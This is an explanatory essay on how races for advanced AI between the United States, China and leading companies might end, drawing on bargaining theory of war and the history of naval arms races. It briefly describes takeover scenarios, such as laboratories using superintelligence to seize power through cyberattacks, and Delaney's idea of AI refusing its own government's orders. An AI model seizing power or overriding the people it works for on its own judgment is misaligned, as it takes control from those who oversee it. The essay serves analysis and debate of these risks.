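# Do races for advanced AI end in lasting settlements or recurring conflict?

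## What would count as a stable outcome of an AI race?

In an AI race, states or companies try to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals and put it to use sooner. Two races are under way in late 2026. The United States and China are competing for leadership, while a handful of companies, most of them American, are competing for the best models and the largest market. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) calls both races "barely controlled". Governments and executives speak of winning them, but whether a win would last depends on what follows, which might be one side's dominance, a deal, a stand-off, an endless rivalry or a series of attacks.

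### Who is racing, and for what

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by leading in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, data centres or energy. Segal thinks they may never catch up if the best models still require huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and also speed up the development of their successors.

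Sources differ on which companies are in the race. Ferguson counts around five serious contenders, "perhaps just two", and a dozen at most. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three released flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and the Chinese company Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max in the same period. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models that the three American companies and Meta had released by then that year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest between the countries, mentions two more Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees a race between only Anthropic and OpenAI.

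The contests overlap, and an American victory over China would not settle who had won within the United States. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal non-defence research money in the 2025 fiscal year. The government therefore relies on the companies for its national lead, but it does not fully control them. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

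The US government's stated aim is to lead in AI indefinitely. In the opening message of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, his officials wrote that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. They compared the contest to the space race.

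China's president, Xi Jinping, describes his country's aims in AI differently to different audiences. At an international conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, interpreted the speech as part of a diplomatic effort to challenge American dominance. Fifteen months earlier, Xi had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The two statements are broadly consistent if China wants to be strong in AI at home and to stop any other country from monopolising it abroad. The American and Chinese governments have also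 begun to discuss shared dangers, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects them to keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump has given no details of the "joint guardrails" he announced in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

For Anthropic, winning means that the United States and its allies "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over Chinese laboratories by 2028, chiefly by tightening export controls on advanced chips and stopping those laboratories from copying American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures, since they would hold back some of its competitors, and a critic in the newsletter ChinAI has likened the company's certainty about the contest to religious dogma. The companies measure themselves against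 one another by model quality, revenue and market value. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November valued it at $1.3 trillion.

### How capable the AI becomes

A race for somewhat better software could end very differently from a race for machines that outthink everyone, so the terms for levels of capability matter. *Advanced AI* is the loosest term, covering both the most capable current systems and those that companies expect to build next.

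*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI able to do most cognitive work as well as people, though writers differ over the details. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) did not use a common definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, but their editors found that most definitions shared the idea of a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with a degree of autonomy.

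*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work, and Segal calls it hypothetical. As of 2026, however, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so when officials speak of a dialogue on superintelligence, they mean one on AI in general. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the abbreviation "SI" has spread to news reports such as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

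A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. A country would lack it if it could dictate to only one of its rivals, or to all of them for only a year. Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would qualify depends on what the leader could do to its rivals in that time and whether the effects would outlast the lead. Segal sketches an extreme case in which laboratories with superintelligence launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or build exotic weapons "to seize power". One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help and the successor does the same. Hashim and colleagues describe growing fears, in November 2026, that the leading companies are close to recursive self-improvement. Being close to it would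 not establish that the resulting lead was decisive.

### Five ways it could end

A *settlement* is an imposed or negotiated division of power or benefits that the parties stop contesting by force or by racing. Some endings include a settlement, while others are better described as the contest continuing in a particular form.

Dominance by one actor means that a single government or company gets far enough ahead to set the terms for everyone else. For example, the United States might have models that can find the weak points in any rival's networks before the rival can repair them, and chips that every other country must license. Other countries would remain formally independent and keep their armies, but they would need permission to train a large model. The Trump administration expects American dominance, though perhaps in a less extreme form. On the web page for its *AI Action Plan*, the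 White House promises that "our Nation will win".

In a negotiated settlement, rivals agree on limits and keep to them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would, for instance, watermark military AI or run it on distinct hardware so that others could tell it apart from civilian AI. Companies that complied could charge governments a premium, and those that refused would risk losing access to lucrative markets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that rivals would have reasons to join, but they stop short of predicting that they will.

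A balance of mutual threat requires no agreement, because each side can hurt the other so badly that neither dares to attack. James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects nuclear weapons to keep the great powers in this position even after AGI arrives. He argues that even if one state used AGI to build a much larger economy and much stronger conventional forces, it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It could not count on destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against those that survived.

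Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" and objects to the word "race" because it can suggest a finish line. It divides the contest into four fronts: who builds the most capable models, who makes best use of them at home, who supplies them to the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. In 2035, for example, the United States might have better models and China better factory robots, each trying to overtake the other where it was behind, with no war or treaty in sight.

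In a pattern of recurring war or sabotage, a data centre might burn down without anyone admitting responsibility, and some months later malicious code might wreck a chip plant on the other side. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, observes that such attacks could stay covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. Ferguson expects open confrontation more than the others do. He thinks a crisis over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most sophisticated chips, is much closer than most experts assume, and that China could start it without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. Such a crisis would become a recurring conflict if each truce left the chip plants in dispute.

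The race between countries and the race between companies could end differently. One American company could outlast all the others while the United States and China remained deadlocked. Outcomes can also overlap, since countries may maintain a nuclear balance while competing in a technological contest that none of them ever wins.

### Durability, reach of force and reversibility

Three properties help tell these outcomes apart. *Durability* is how long an outcome lasts before someone seriously challenges it. *Reach of force* is how many rivals an actor can compel or disarm with losses it will accept, over what distance, and in what respects. *Reversibility* is whether losers, successors or later generations could undo an outcome, and what they would have to give up to do so.

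The definition of reach includes a clause about cost, and the American war against Iran in 2026 shows why. The Pentagon claimed that more than 2,000 targets were struck in four days. In Ferguson's account, American power was enough to kill Iran's supreme leader and devastate its military capabilities. Iran nevertheless closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone attacks, and by June, Ferguson writes, the US government was tacitly admitting that it could not reopen the strait by force at an acceptable cost. The United States could destroy a great deal at that distance but could not make Iran do what it wanted. An AI system that finds targets faster adds to a country's ability to destroy, but perhaps adds little to its ability to make an opponent comply.

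The three properties need not occur together. An outcome resting on overwhelming force may not last, and one that lasts may still be reversible. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from August 1945, an enormous advantage, but its monopoly was over by August 1949. The non-proliferation regime, the body of treaties and inspections that restrains the spread of nuclear weapons, dates from the late 1960s. It has lasted for more than half a century but remains reversible, and Ferguson believes that it now threatens to unravel. Fearon's balance of mutual threat would last because neither side has enough force to disarm the other.

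A short-lived outcome can also include an irreversible step. Some companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic warns that people can then strip out the safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. A company might lead for only a few months with such a model, but the model would still be in circulation years later.

Rivals can also remain at peace while they continue to race. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals against each other for some four decades without going to war with each other. The world still has about 12,300 warheads, by Ferguson's figures, and the number is rising as China adds to its stock. A decade without conflict between the United States and China would therefore be weak evidence that they had settled anything about AI. A continuing build-up of chips and data centres would not by itself mean that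 peace was failing.

### Stable for whom?

Specialists in international security tend to use "stability" narrowly. Kreps and colleagues note that contributors to the collection they edited generally use it to mean the absence of conflict between states, and researchers at RAND's *Stability* project likewise look for ways to prevent a war between great powers over advanced AI. This usage is reasonable given the damage such a war could do, but it oddly means that a tyranny counts as stable if it is at peace with its neighbours or if no other states remain.

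AI might make tyranny more durable. Anthropic argues that rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that this need has limited how far authoritarian rule could extend. Police officers can refuse orders and soldiers can change sides, but a government that could use machines instead would have less to fear from either. Anthropic is concerned with the Chinese Communist Party, but the same technology would help any ruler, including an elected government that stopped holding elections or a company that had seized power in the way Segal describes.

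Milder outcomes raise the same difficulty. A cartel of leading states and companies might hold for decades because it suited its members, even if it harmed the countries outside it, which would then have good reason to hope it broke down. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without letting their rivalry "harden into domination or permanent confrontation". Either outcome could last a very long time.

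## Why do rivals sometimes fight when both would gain from a settlement?

War harms winners as well as losers. If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, both would do better to agree on that result in advance and keep the lives, money and cities that the fighting would destroy. Wars still happen, and whatever keeps rivals from reaching a deal can also break one they have reached. The causes of war therefore also affect how long a peace, or a truce in a race, will last.

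### The bargaining range

Much of the modern theory starts from a model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states want the same province, which is worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole province, and each loses 10 to the war whatever the outcome. War is therefore worth 40 to each state (half of 100, minus the 10 lost in fighting). Both would do better with a 55–45 split, or with any other division that gives each of them more than 40. The *bargaining range*, the set of deals that both prefer to war, therefore runs from 40 to 60.

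In general, if one side wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are a and b as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever the first side's share lies between p − a and p + b. A stronger army shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If each side's costs are 10 percent of the prize and one side's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, its share must lie between 60 and 80 percent. The weaker side does worse than before, but still better than it would by fighting. The range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so the more destructive a war would be, the more settlements both sides would prefer to it.

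Fearon argued that even a government that expects to gain more from a war than it would lose should prefer a bargain that brings the same gains without the losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the government could not get such a bargain. Many earlier scholars thought they had explained a war once they had shown that each government expected a net gain. Fearon made a similar objection to explanations based on anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy leaves states free to fight, but it does not explain why they would choose such a destructive way to settle a dispute.

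The same calculation can apply to a race without fighting, with spending on chips, power stations and secrecy in place of the losses from war. The comparison is less exact because racing also produces useful AI, whereas wartime destruction produces nothing useful.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Governments know things about their own forces and determination that their rivals do not. Suppose each side in the example has private reasons to put its chance of winning at 70 per cent. After costs of 10, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. At these costs, the bargaining range disappears once both sides put their chances above 60 per cent.

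Rivals could share what they know, work out the true odds and make a deal, so ignorance alone cannot explain war. Fearon argues that each side also has a motive to mislead the other. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 and both know the odds are even. War would cost the first state 10, but it cannot tell whether war would cost its rival 10 or 30. A rival that would lose 10 will settle for a share of 40, while one that would lose 30 will settle for 20. The first state can safely demand 60, or demand 80 and risk a war. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival has the higher costs, demanding 80 is worth 68 on average, so a rational government will accept the 30 per cent risk of war. Asking the rival would not help, because either kind of rival would claim that its costs were low.

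To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. Fearon points out that these signals can increase the danger. Words are safer but are often not believed. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

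Military strength can be even harder to reveal than determination. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if his forces attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had merely claimed these advantages, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

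AI could be even harder to judge from outside. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images let analysts estimate the size of a rival's data centres but don't show which algorithms run inside them, though a well-placed spy might find out. If Goldstein is right in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are notoriously difficult to measure, even a system's owner may be unsure what it can do.

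Fighting can reveal how strong each side is. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, observes that nearly all wars end because the combatants agree to stop while they could still fight. He therefore treats war as part of the bargaining, and thinks it misleading to call it a single choice governments make before the fighting starts. On this view, a war should end fairly soon after the armies have shown what they can do. Many wars between states fit that pattern. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites an average of about fifteen months for the 78 fought between 1816 and 1985. Civil wars fit it much less well. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually had a good idea of each other's strength and tactics.

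More information can also bring a war closer. In 1938 British officials were unsure how far Hitler's ambitions went, and Britain and France made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. A few days before war broke out in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. In Powell's interpretation, Britain became more willing to fight because it had learned more about Hitler's ambitions.

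### Promises that neither side can trust

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise to leave the other alone. People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here, because the victim of a betrayal would be dead and unable to retaliate.

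If attacking first brings a large advantage, neither state can rely on the other to keep a settlement. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if both attack at once, but a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance to 65 per cent. Suppose also that each state loses the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is in dispute by fighting. Each would then need a share of at least 55 per cent to refrain from a surprise attack, and together they would need 110 per cent. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at once, but neither could trust the other to respect it. In general, no settlement is safe from surprise attack when the gap between the chances of winning by striking first and striking second exceeds the two states' combined losses from war. In this example, the gap is 30 points and the losses total 20. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to start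 a war. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking, but they had lived in peace until then with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable settlements and so make other disputes more dangerous.

The gunslingers' predicament resembles the *security dilemma*, in which a state makes others less safe by trying to protect itself. An AI system that finds flaws in a country's own networks, so that engineers can repair them, will also find flaws in its neighbours' networks. The neighbours cannot be sure it will be used only for defence, so they build one too. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well drive arms races, but he does not think it explains war by itself. A government that expects its build-up to provoke an attack has reason to bargain, and if it does not expect the attack, it has miscalculated, which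 leaves unexplained why the two sides could not clear up the mistake. The distrust in a security dilemma also tends to come from uncertainty about what the other side wants, whereas a commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when two governments understand each other's aims perfectly.

Some concessions are risky because they strengthen whoever receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded several tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A government that gave a rival advanced chips would have the same worry, since the chips would help the rival press its next demand.

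### When power shifts

Powell argues that these commitment problems all stem from large, rapid shifts in power. A two-period model is enough to show how such a shift can start a war.

A declining state and a rising one have a prize of 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner keeps both. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning today and would lose 20 from the fighting itself, so war is worth 120 to it (0.7 × 200 − 20). By tomorrow its chance of winning will have dropped to 0.2, and it would lose 10 from fighting over the remaining 100. War would then be worth only 10 to it (0.2 × 100 − 10), so if the rising state sets tomorrow's terms, it need not offer more than 10. Even if the rising state gives up all of today's prize, peace is worth only 110 to the declining state, so it attacks today.

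Both states would have done better with a deal that gave the declining state 100 today and 25 tomorrow. The declining state would get 125 instead of the 120 it gets from war today, and the rising state would get 75 instead of 40, if fighting also reduces its payoff by 20. But tomorrow the rising state could cut the promised 25 to just over 10, and its rival would accept that rather than fight. Both know this today, so the declining state can't rely on the promise.

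A smaller fall would have kept the peace:

| Declining state's chance of winning tomorrow | What it could get by fighting tomorrow | Most that peace can be worth to it | Value of war today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 130 | 120 |

At 0.3 the declining state has nothing to gain by attacking, and at 0.4 it would lose by it.

The result also depends on who makes tomorrow's offer, and in Fearon's model the rising state does. If the declining state made it instead, it could keep up to 30, because the rising state would expect only 70 from a war tomorrow (0.8 × 100 − 10). Peace would then be worth up to 130 to the declining state, and the war would not happen. Powell gives a stricter condition under which no offer can prevent war, whoever makes it. War follows when the amount the rising state could get by fighting grows by more than the *bargaining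 surplus*, which is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could get by fighting now. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning today were 0.8. War would be worth 140 to it and 20 to the rising state, leaving a surplus of 40 out of 200. By tomorrow, the value of war to the rising state would have grown from 20 to 70, a gain of 50, so no offer would be enough.

Nobody in this example misjudges the odds, and the declining state need not expect an attack. Fearon says it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing power for a similar reason. A stronger Russia could hurt them without invading anyone, by pursuing a bolder policy in the Balkans that endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this fear made the Germans more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself,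 since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

In the example, power shifts regardless of what anyone does, as it might through economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which a government can choose not to make. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it makes the government stronger, and the threat deters the government from starting. If they cannot see it, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is finished. Rivals who suspect this may attack without conclusive evidence.

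Inspection therefore helps most when the rising side can hold back. It would not help the two states in the example, which fight even though they know the odds exactly. AI is an intermediate case, because companies build it for profit as well as for governments, and a state that gave up the military advantage might also have to give up some economic growth. Still, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms.

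### What makes a settlement last

A settlement holds as long as neither side could do better by fighting. In the first example, with costs of 10 each, an even split holds until one side's chance of winning passes 60 per cent, because war would then be worth more than 50 to it. A split of 58 to 42 is also better than war for both sides when the odds are even, but it fails once the side with 42 has more than a 52 per cent chance of winning. Terms that match the balance of power leave the most room for that balance to shift in either direction before one side prefers war.

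The more harm a war would do, the larger the shift in the odds a settlement can survive. If war would do each side harm worth 60, an even split survives any change in the odds, since even certain victory would be worth only 40. This helps to explain why Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep the great powers from invading one another after AGI arrives. The prospect of such harm also allows bad terms to last. If war would do the same harm, a state with a share of only 5 would put up with it until its chance of winning passed 65 per cent.

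Gradual shifts in power give rivals time to revise the terms of a settlement. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength. If each small transfer only slightly changes the odds of winning a war, the weaker side keeps conceding and the two never fight. If a small transfer changes those odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might, they can end up at war. A settlement over AI would be easier to maintain if capabilities improved steadily than if one training run produced a sudden leap.

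An enforcer could have saved the deal of 100 today and 25 tomorrow by making the rising state hand over the 25. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which spares the parties to a contract the cost of going to court but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling. American AI companies can enforce contracts with each other in court, but no court has power over both the United States and China. Delaney suggests that AI might partly make up for the lack of an enforcer if it refused to help its own government overpower others.

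A victor may instead try to leave the loser unable to fight again. The two-period example assumes this succeeds, because the winner takes both prizes and never has to bargain again. But Wagner observes that nearly all wars end by agreement, which suggests that few victors manage it. Most have to deal with a loser that could recover and, if it does, will press for better terms. The loser also has a reason to hesitate before settling. Fearon's later paper *Fighting rather than Bargaining* argues that a side that accepts an offer when nobody can guarantee the agreement may reveal that it would take an even worse deal rather than go back to war.

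Guarding a settlement also costs money, and Powell shows that this cost can itself be a reason for war. Suppose two rivals together spend a quarter of their resources every year on deterring each other. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of their resources, but the winner would no longer have to spend anything on deterrence. If both care enough about the distant future, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying that cost for the rest of the Cold War, so even an expensive stand-off can last for decades.

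### Misjudgement, politics and prizes that resist division

Fearon's model treats each government as a single rational person, but he acknowledged that real governments often do not behave this way. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, and military analysts with the same facts may disagree because wars are too complicated to predict. Fearon also offered some evidence against his own account. Rational leaders who meet unexpectedly firm resistance should conclude that their opponent may be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. If overconfidence is mostly ordinary misjudgement, then opening laboratories or arsenals to inspection will do less to prevent war than the model implies.

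Domestic politics can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides would accept. Powell considers a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a deal. Suppose that war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100 and that the odds are even, so that both countries would again gain from a deal giving each between 40 and 60. The faction has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power if it makes a deal and an 80 per cent chance if it wins a war, and it gets nothing if it loses power. War is worth 32 to the faction, because it has a 40 per cent chance of both winning and keeping power, and the prize would then be worth 80. A deal is worth half of what the country receives, so the faction will refuse anything below 64. The other country will not offer more than 60, so they fight, although a deal would have left both countries better off.

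Gartzke also objects, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient. Many rivals hide their strength and distrust each other's promises without fighting. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular pair went to war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The theory can show which circumstances make war more likely, but not when the next war will start.

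Some prizes also seem impossible to divide. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, and only one prince could hold the throne at a time. Fearon thinks that most disputes leave room for compromise, because states can add money or concessions on other matters, although nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a settlement, because two states could draw lots for it. At even odds, the draw is worth 50 to each state, against 40 for a war. But the loser could still go to war, so Powell counts indivisibility as another commitment problem.

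Sovereignty is the hardest case, because a state that gives it up can no longer resist if the other side breaks the agreement. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would raise the same problem. Two rivals cannot both hold one, though they could share the wealth that came with it. Delaney argues that other countries would find a rival's superintelligence very attractive if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and leave them alone. But once the owner had a decisive advantage, nobody could enforce that guarantee.

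## How did earlier races for powerful technologies end?

Earlier races between states ended in war, in an agreement, or with one side giving up, and several of the rivals later raced again. The best-known list is in the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), which defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in weapons by two states or coalitions with conflicting aims or mutual fears. Huntington left out countries that armed for reasons other than competition with a rival, such as the United States when it expanded its navy in the 1880s and 1890s. He lists thirteen races since 1840, twelve of which were over by the time he wrote.

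The table groups those twelve races by the endings an editor assigned them when the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987. The average lengths are calculated from Huntington's dates.

| Ending | Races | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| War | France–Germany 1911–14 and 1934–39; Soviet Union–Germany 1934–41; Germany–Britain (air) 1934–39; United States–Japan 1934–41 | 5.4 years |
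| Agreement | Argentina–Chile 1890–1902; Britain–United States 1916–30; Japan–United States 1916–22 | 10.7 years |
| The race petered out | France–Britain 1840–66; France–Germany 1874–94; Britain against France and Russia 1884–1904; Britain–Germany 1898–1912 | 20 years |

Huntington thought the danger of war was greatest early in an arms race. When a challenger starts to arm, its rival may attack while it is still ahead. If the rival does nothing for some years and then rearms in a panic, as Britain and France did in the 1930s, the challenger may decide to fight before it loses what it has gained. If the race continues past these points without war, each side comes to expect the other's increases, and this regularity calms them both.

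The averages support this less strongly than they seem to. A war cuts a race short, so races that end in war would tend to be brief even if the danger were the same every year. Also, four of the five wars in the table were parts of the Second World War, so the table includes only two separate wars.

### Numbers and quality

Huntington also claimed that races in numbers are more dangerous than races in quality. Germany and France raced in numbers before 1914. France reorganised its army in 1889 and called up many more of its young men. Germany added 20,000 soldiers the next year and a larger number three years later. Each round took money and men away from civilian life, and governments stirred up hostility to justify the sacrifice. Huntington argued that the public eventually finds the race harder to bear than the risk of war.

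Huntington compared a race in quality to a series of sprints, each from a new starting line. In the 1850s France had a smaller navy than Britain and turned first to steam and then to ironclads, wooden ships protected by iron plates. By May 1861 it had fifteen ironclads built or under construction against Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, nineteen to thirteen. For about five years France had matched or beaten the world's leading navy in the most advanced ships, and the two countries had stayed at peace. Huntington concluded that innovation helps the weaker side for a time and moves rivals towards equality, which he thought made war less likely. He also thought a race in quality cost less than a race in numbers, because new weapons replace old ones.

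The editor of the reprint suggested another explanation for the pattern. Governments that expect to start a war soon buy large numbers of the weapons they already have, while those that expect years of peace have time for long research programmes. The intention to fight would then cause the race in numbers, and the race itself might add little to the danger of war.

Competition in AI has features of both kinds. Companies buy chips in bulk, and each new generation of models gives those behind another chance to catch up. But Huntington's argument for equality relied on slow production. Turning a design into a fleet took years, and in that time rivals could learn about the new weapon and start building their own. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it to every suitable computer it controls in far less time.

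### Do arms races lead to war?

Twelve cases are too few to show whether racing makes war more likely, so later researchers used larger samples. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before a dispute and multiplied the two rates, treating a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars (82 per cent), compared with three of the other 71 (4 per cent).

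Critics objected that his sample counted many pairs of enemies in the world wars separately, so one war could appear many times. His index could also be high when only one side was arming quickly. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, changed the coding and the index and tested major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 per cent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and almost 77 per cent of the wars occurred without a mutual build-up beforehand. He found no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation.

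Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the competing measures on the competing sets of disputes. The link between arming and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one version of the test, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). Disputes with a race were thus about three times as likely to become wars, yet more than half of the wars came without one. Diehl's 77 per cent is poor evidence that races are harmless, because most wars will come without a race if races are rare. Sample also found that many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

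These studies started from disputes, so they missed any race that prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races independently of disputes, among pairs of "strategic rivals" between 1816 and 1993. The pairs that raced were more likely to have disputes and to go to war, though they should have had fewer disputes if racing deterred attacks.

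It remains hard to tell whether the races caused the wars, because hostile countries are more likely both to arm and to fight. In a hypothetical group of 100 hostile pairs of countries and 100 milder pairs, each hostile pair has a 30 per cent chance of war and each milder pair a 5 per cent chance, whether they race or not. If 80 of the hostile pairs and 20 of the milder pairs race, there will be on average 25 wars among the 100 racing pairs and 10 among the 100 others. Racing would appear to multiply the risk of war by two and a half, even though it has no effect in this example.

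*Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl 1998) calls for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) argues that arming does contribute to war, because leaders schooled in power politics see a dispute differently, and make different choices, when both sides are building up their forces. Gibler and colleagues studied only rivals and used a statistical model that separates what leads to disputes from what turns disputes into wars. Both steps help isolate the effect of arming, but some rivals are still more hostile than others, and a government that privately expects a war will arm for it. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) also points out that almost all of the earlier work concerned major powers. The statistics are good enough to treat an arms race as a warning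 sign, but they give little idea of how much danger would disappear if the race stopped and the quarrel continued.

### Battleships before 1914

Britain led the Anglo-German naval race from start to finish. When Germany began to expand its fleet in 1898, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted it to be able to damage the Royal Navy, without matching it, badly enough to leave Britain vulnerable to France and Russia. He hoped this risk would deter Britain from fighting. The plan backfired because the growing German fleet pushed Britain towards an understanding with both countries.

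In 1905 Britain started work on HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried only heavy guns and made most of the world's battleships obsolete. Many Germans were delighted, because Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26. By 1908 Britain had authorised only twelve dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. Admiral John Fisher, who had pressed for the new ship, argued that other navies were about to build one anyway, and Huntington thinks he was right. Germany's dreadnought strength peaked in 1911 at 64 per cent of Britain's.

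Britain used its naval lead mainly to stay ahead and to propose limits. German leaders saw the proposals as an attempt to freeze the race when Britain's advantage was greatest. They also periodically feared a surprise attack on their fleet, which some senior British figures talked about but the government never seriously considered. In 1909 the British government ordered four extra dreadnoughts because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, a suspicion that later proved groundless.

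Formal talks between Britain and Germany failed, but in 1912 Tirpitz accepted a ratio of sixteen British capital ships (the largest warships) to ten German ones. Relations improved, and Germany returned to building up its army against France. In 1914 the two countries went to war. The 1987 editor's label, "petered out", accurately describes the battleship race but does not cover the rivalry behind it.

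### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began competing to build warships. The United States had the industry to outbuild the other two, but it offered to stop. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in capital ships, and France and Italy accepted smaller shares.

Huntington gives two reasons why this agreement succeeded where others had failed. It was part of a wider settlement in East Asia, in which Britain and Japan ended their alliance and the powers temporarily set aside their disputes over China. It was also narrow. It mainly limited battleships, which many people, particularly in the United States, already thought were past their best, so governments gave up less than they seemed to. Britain and the United States kept competing in cruisers until another treaty limited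 those in 1930.

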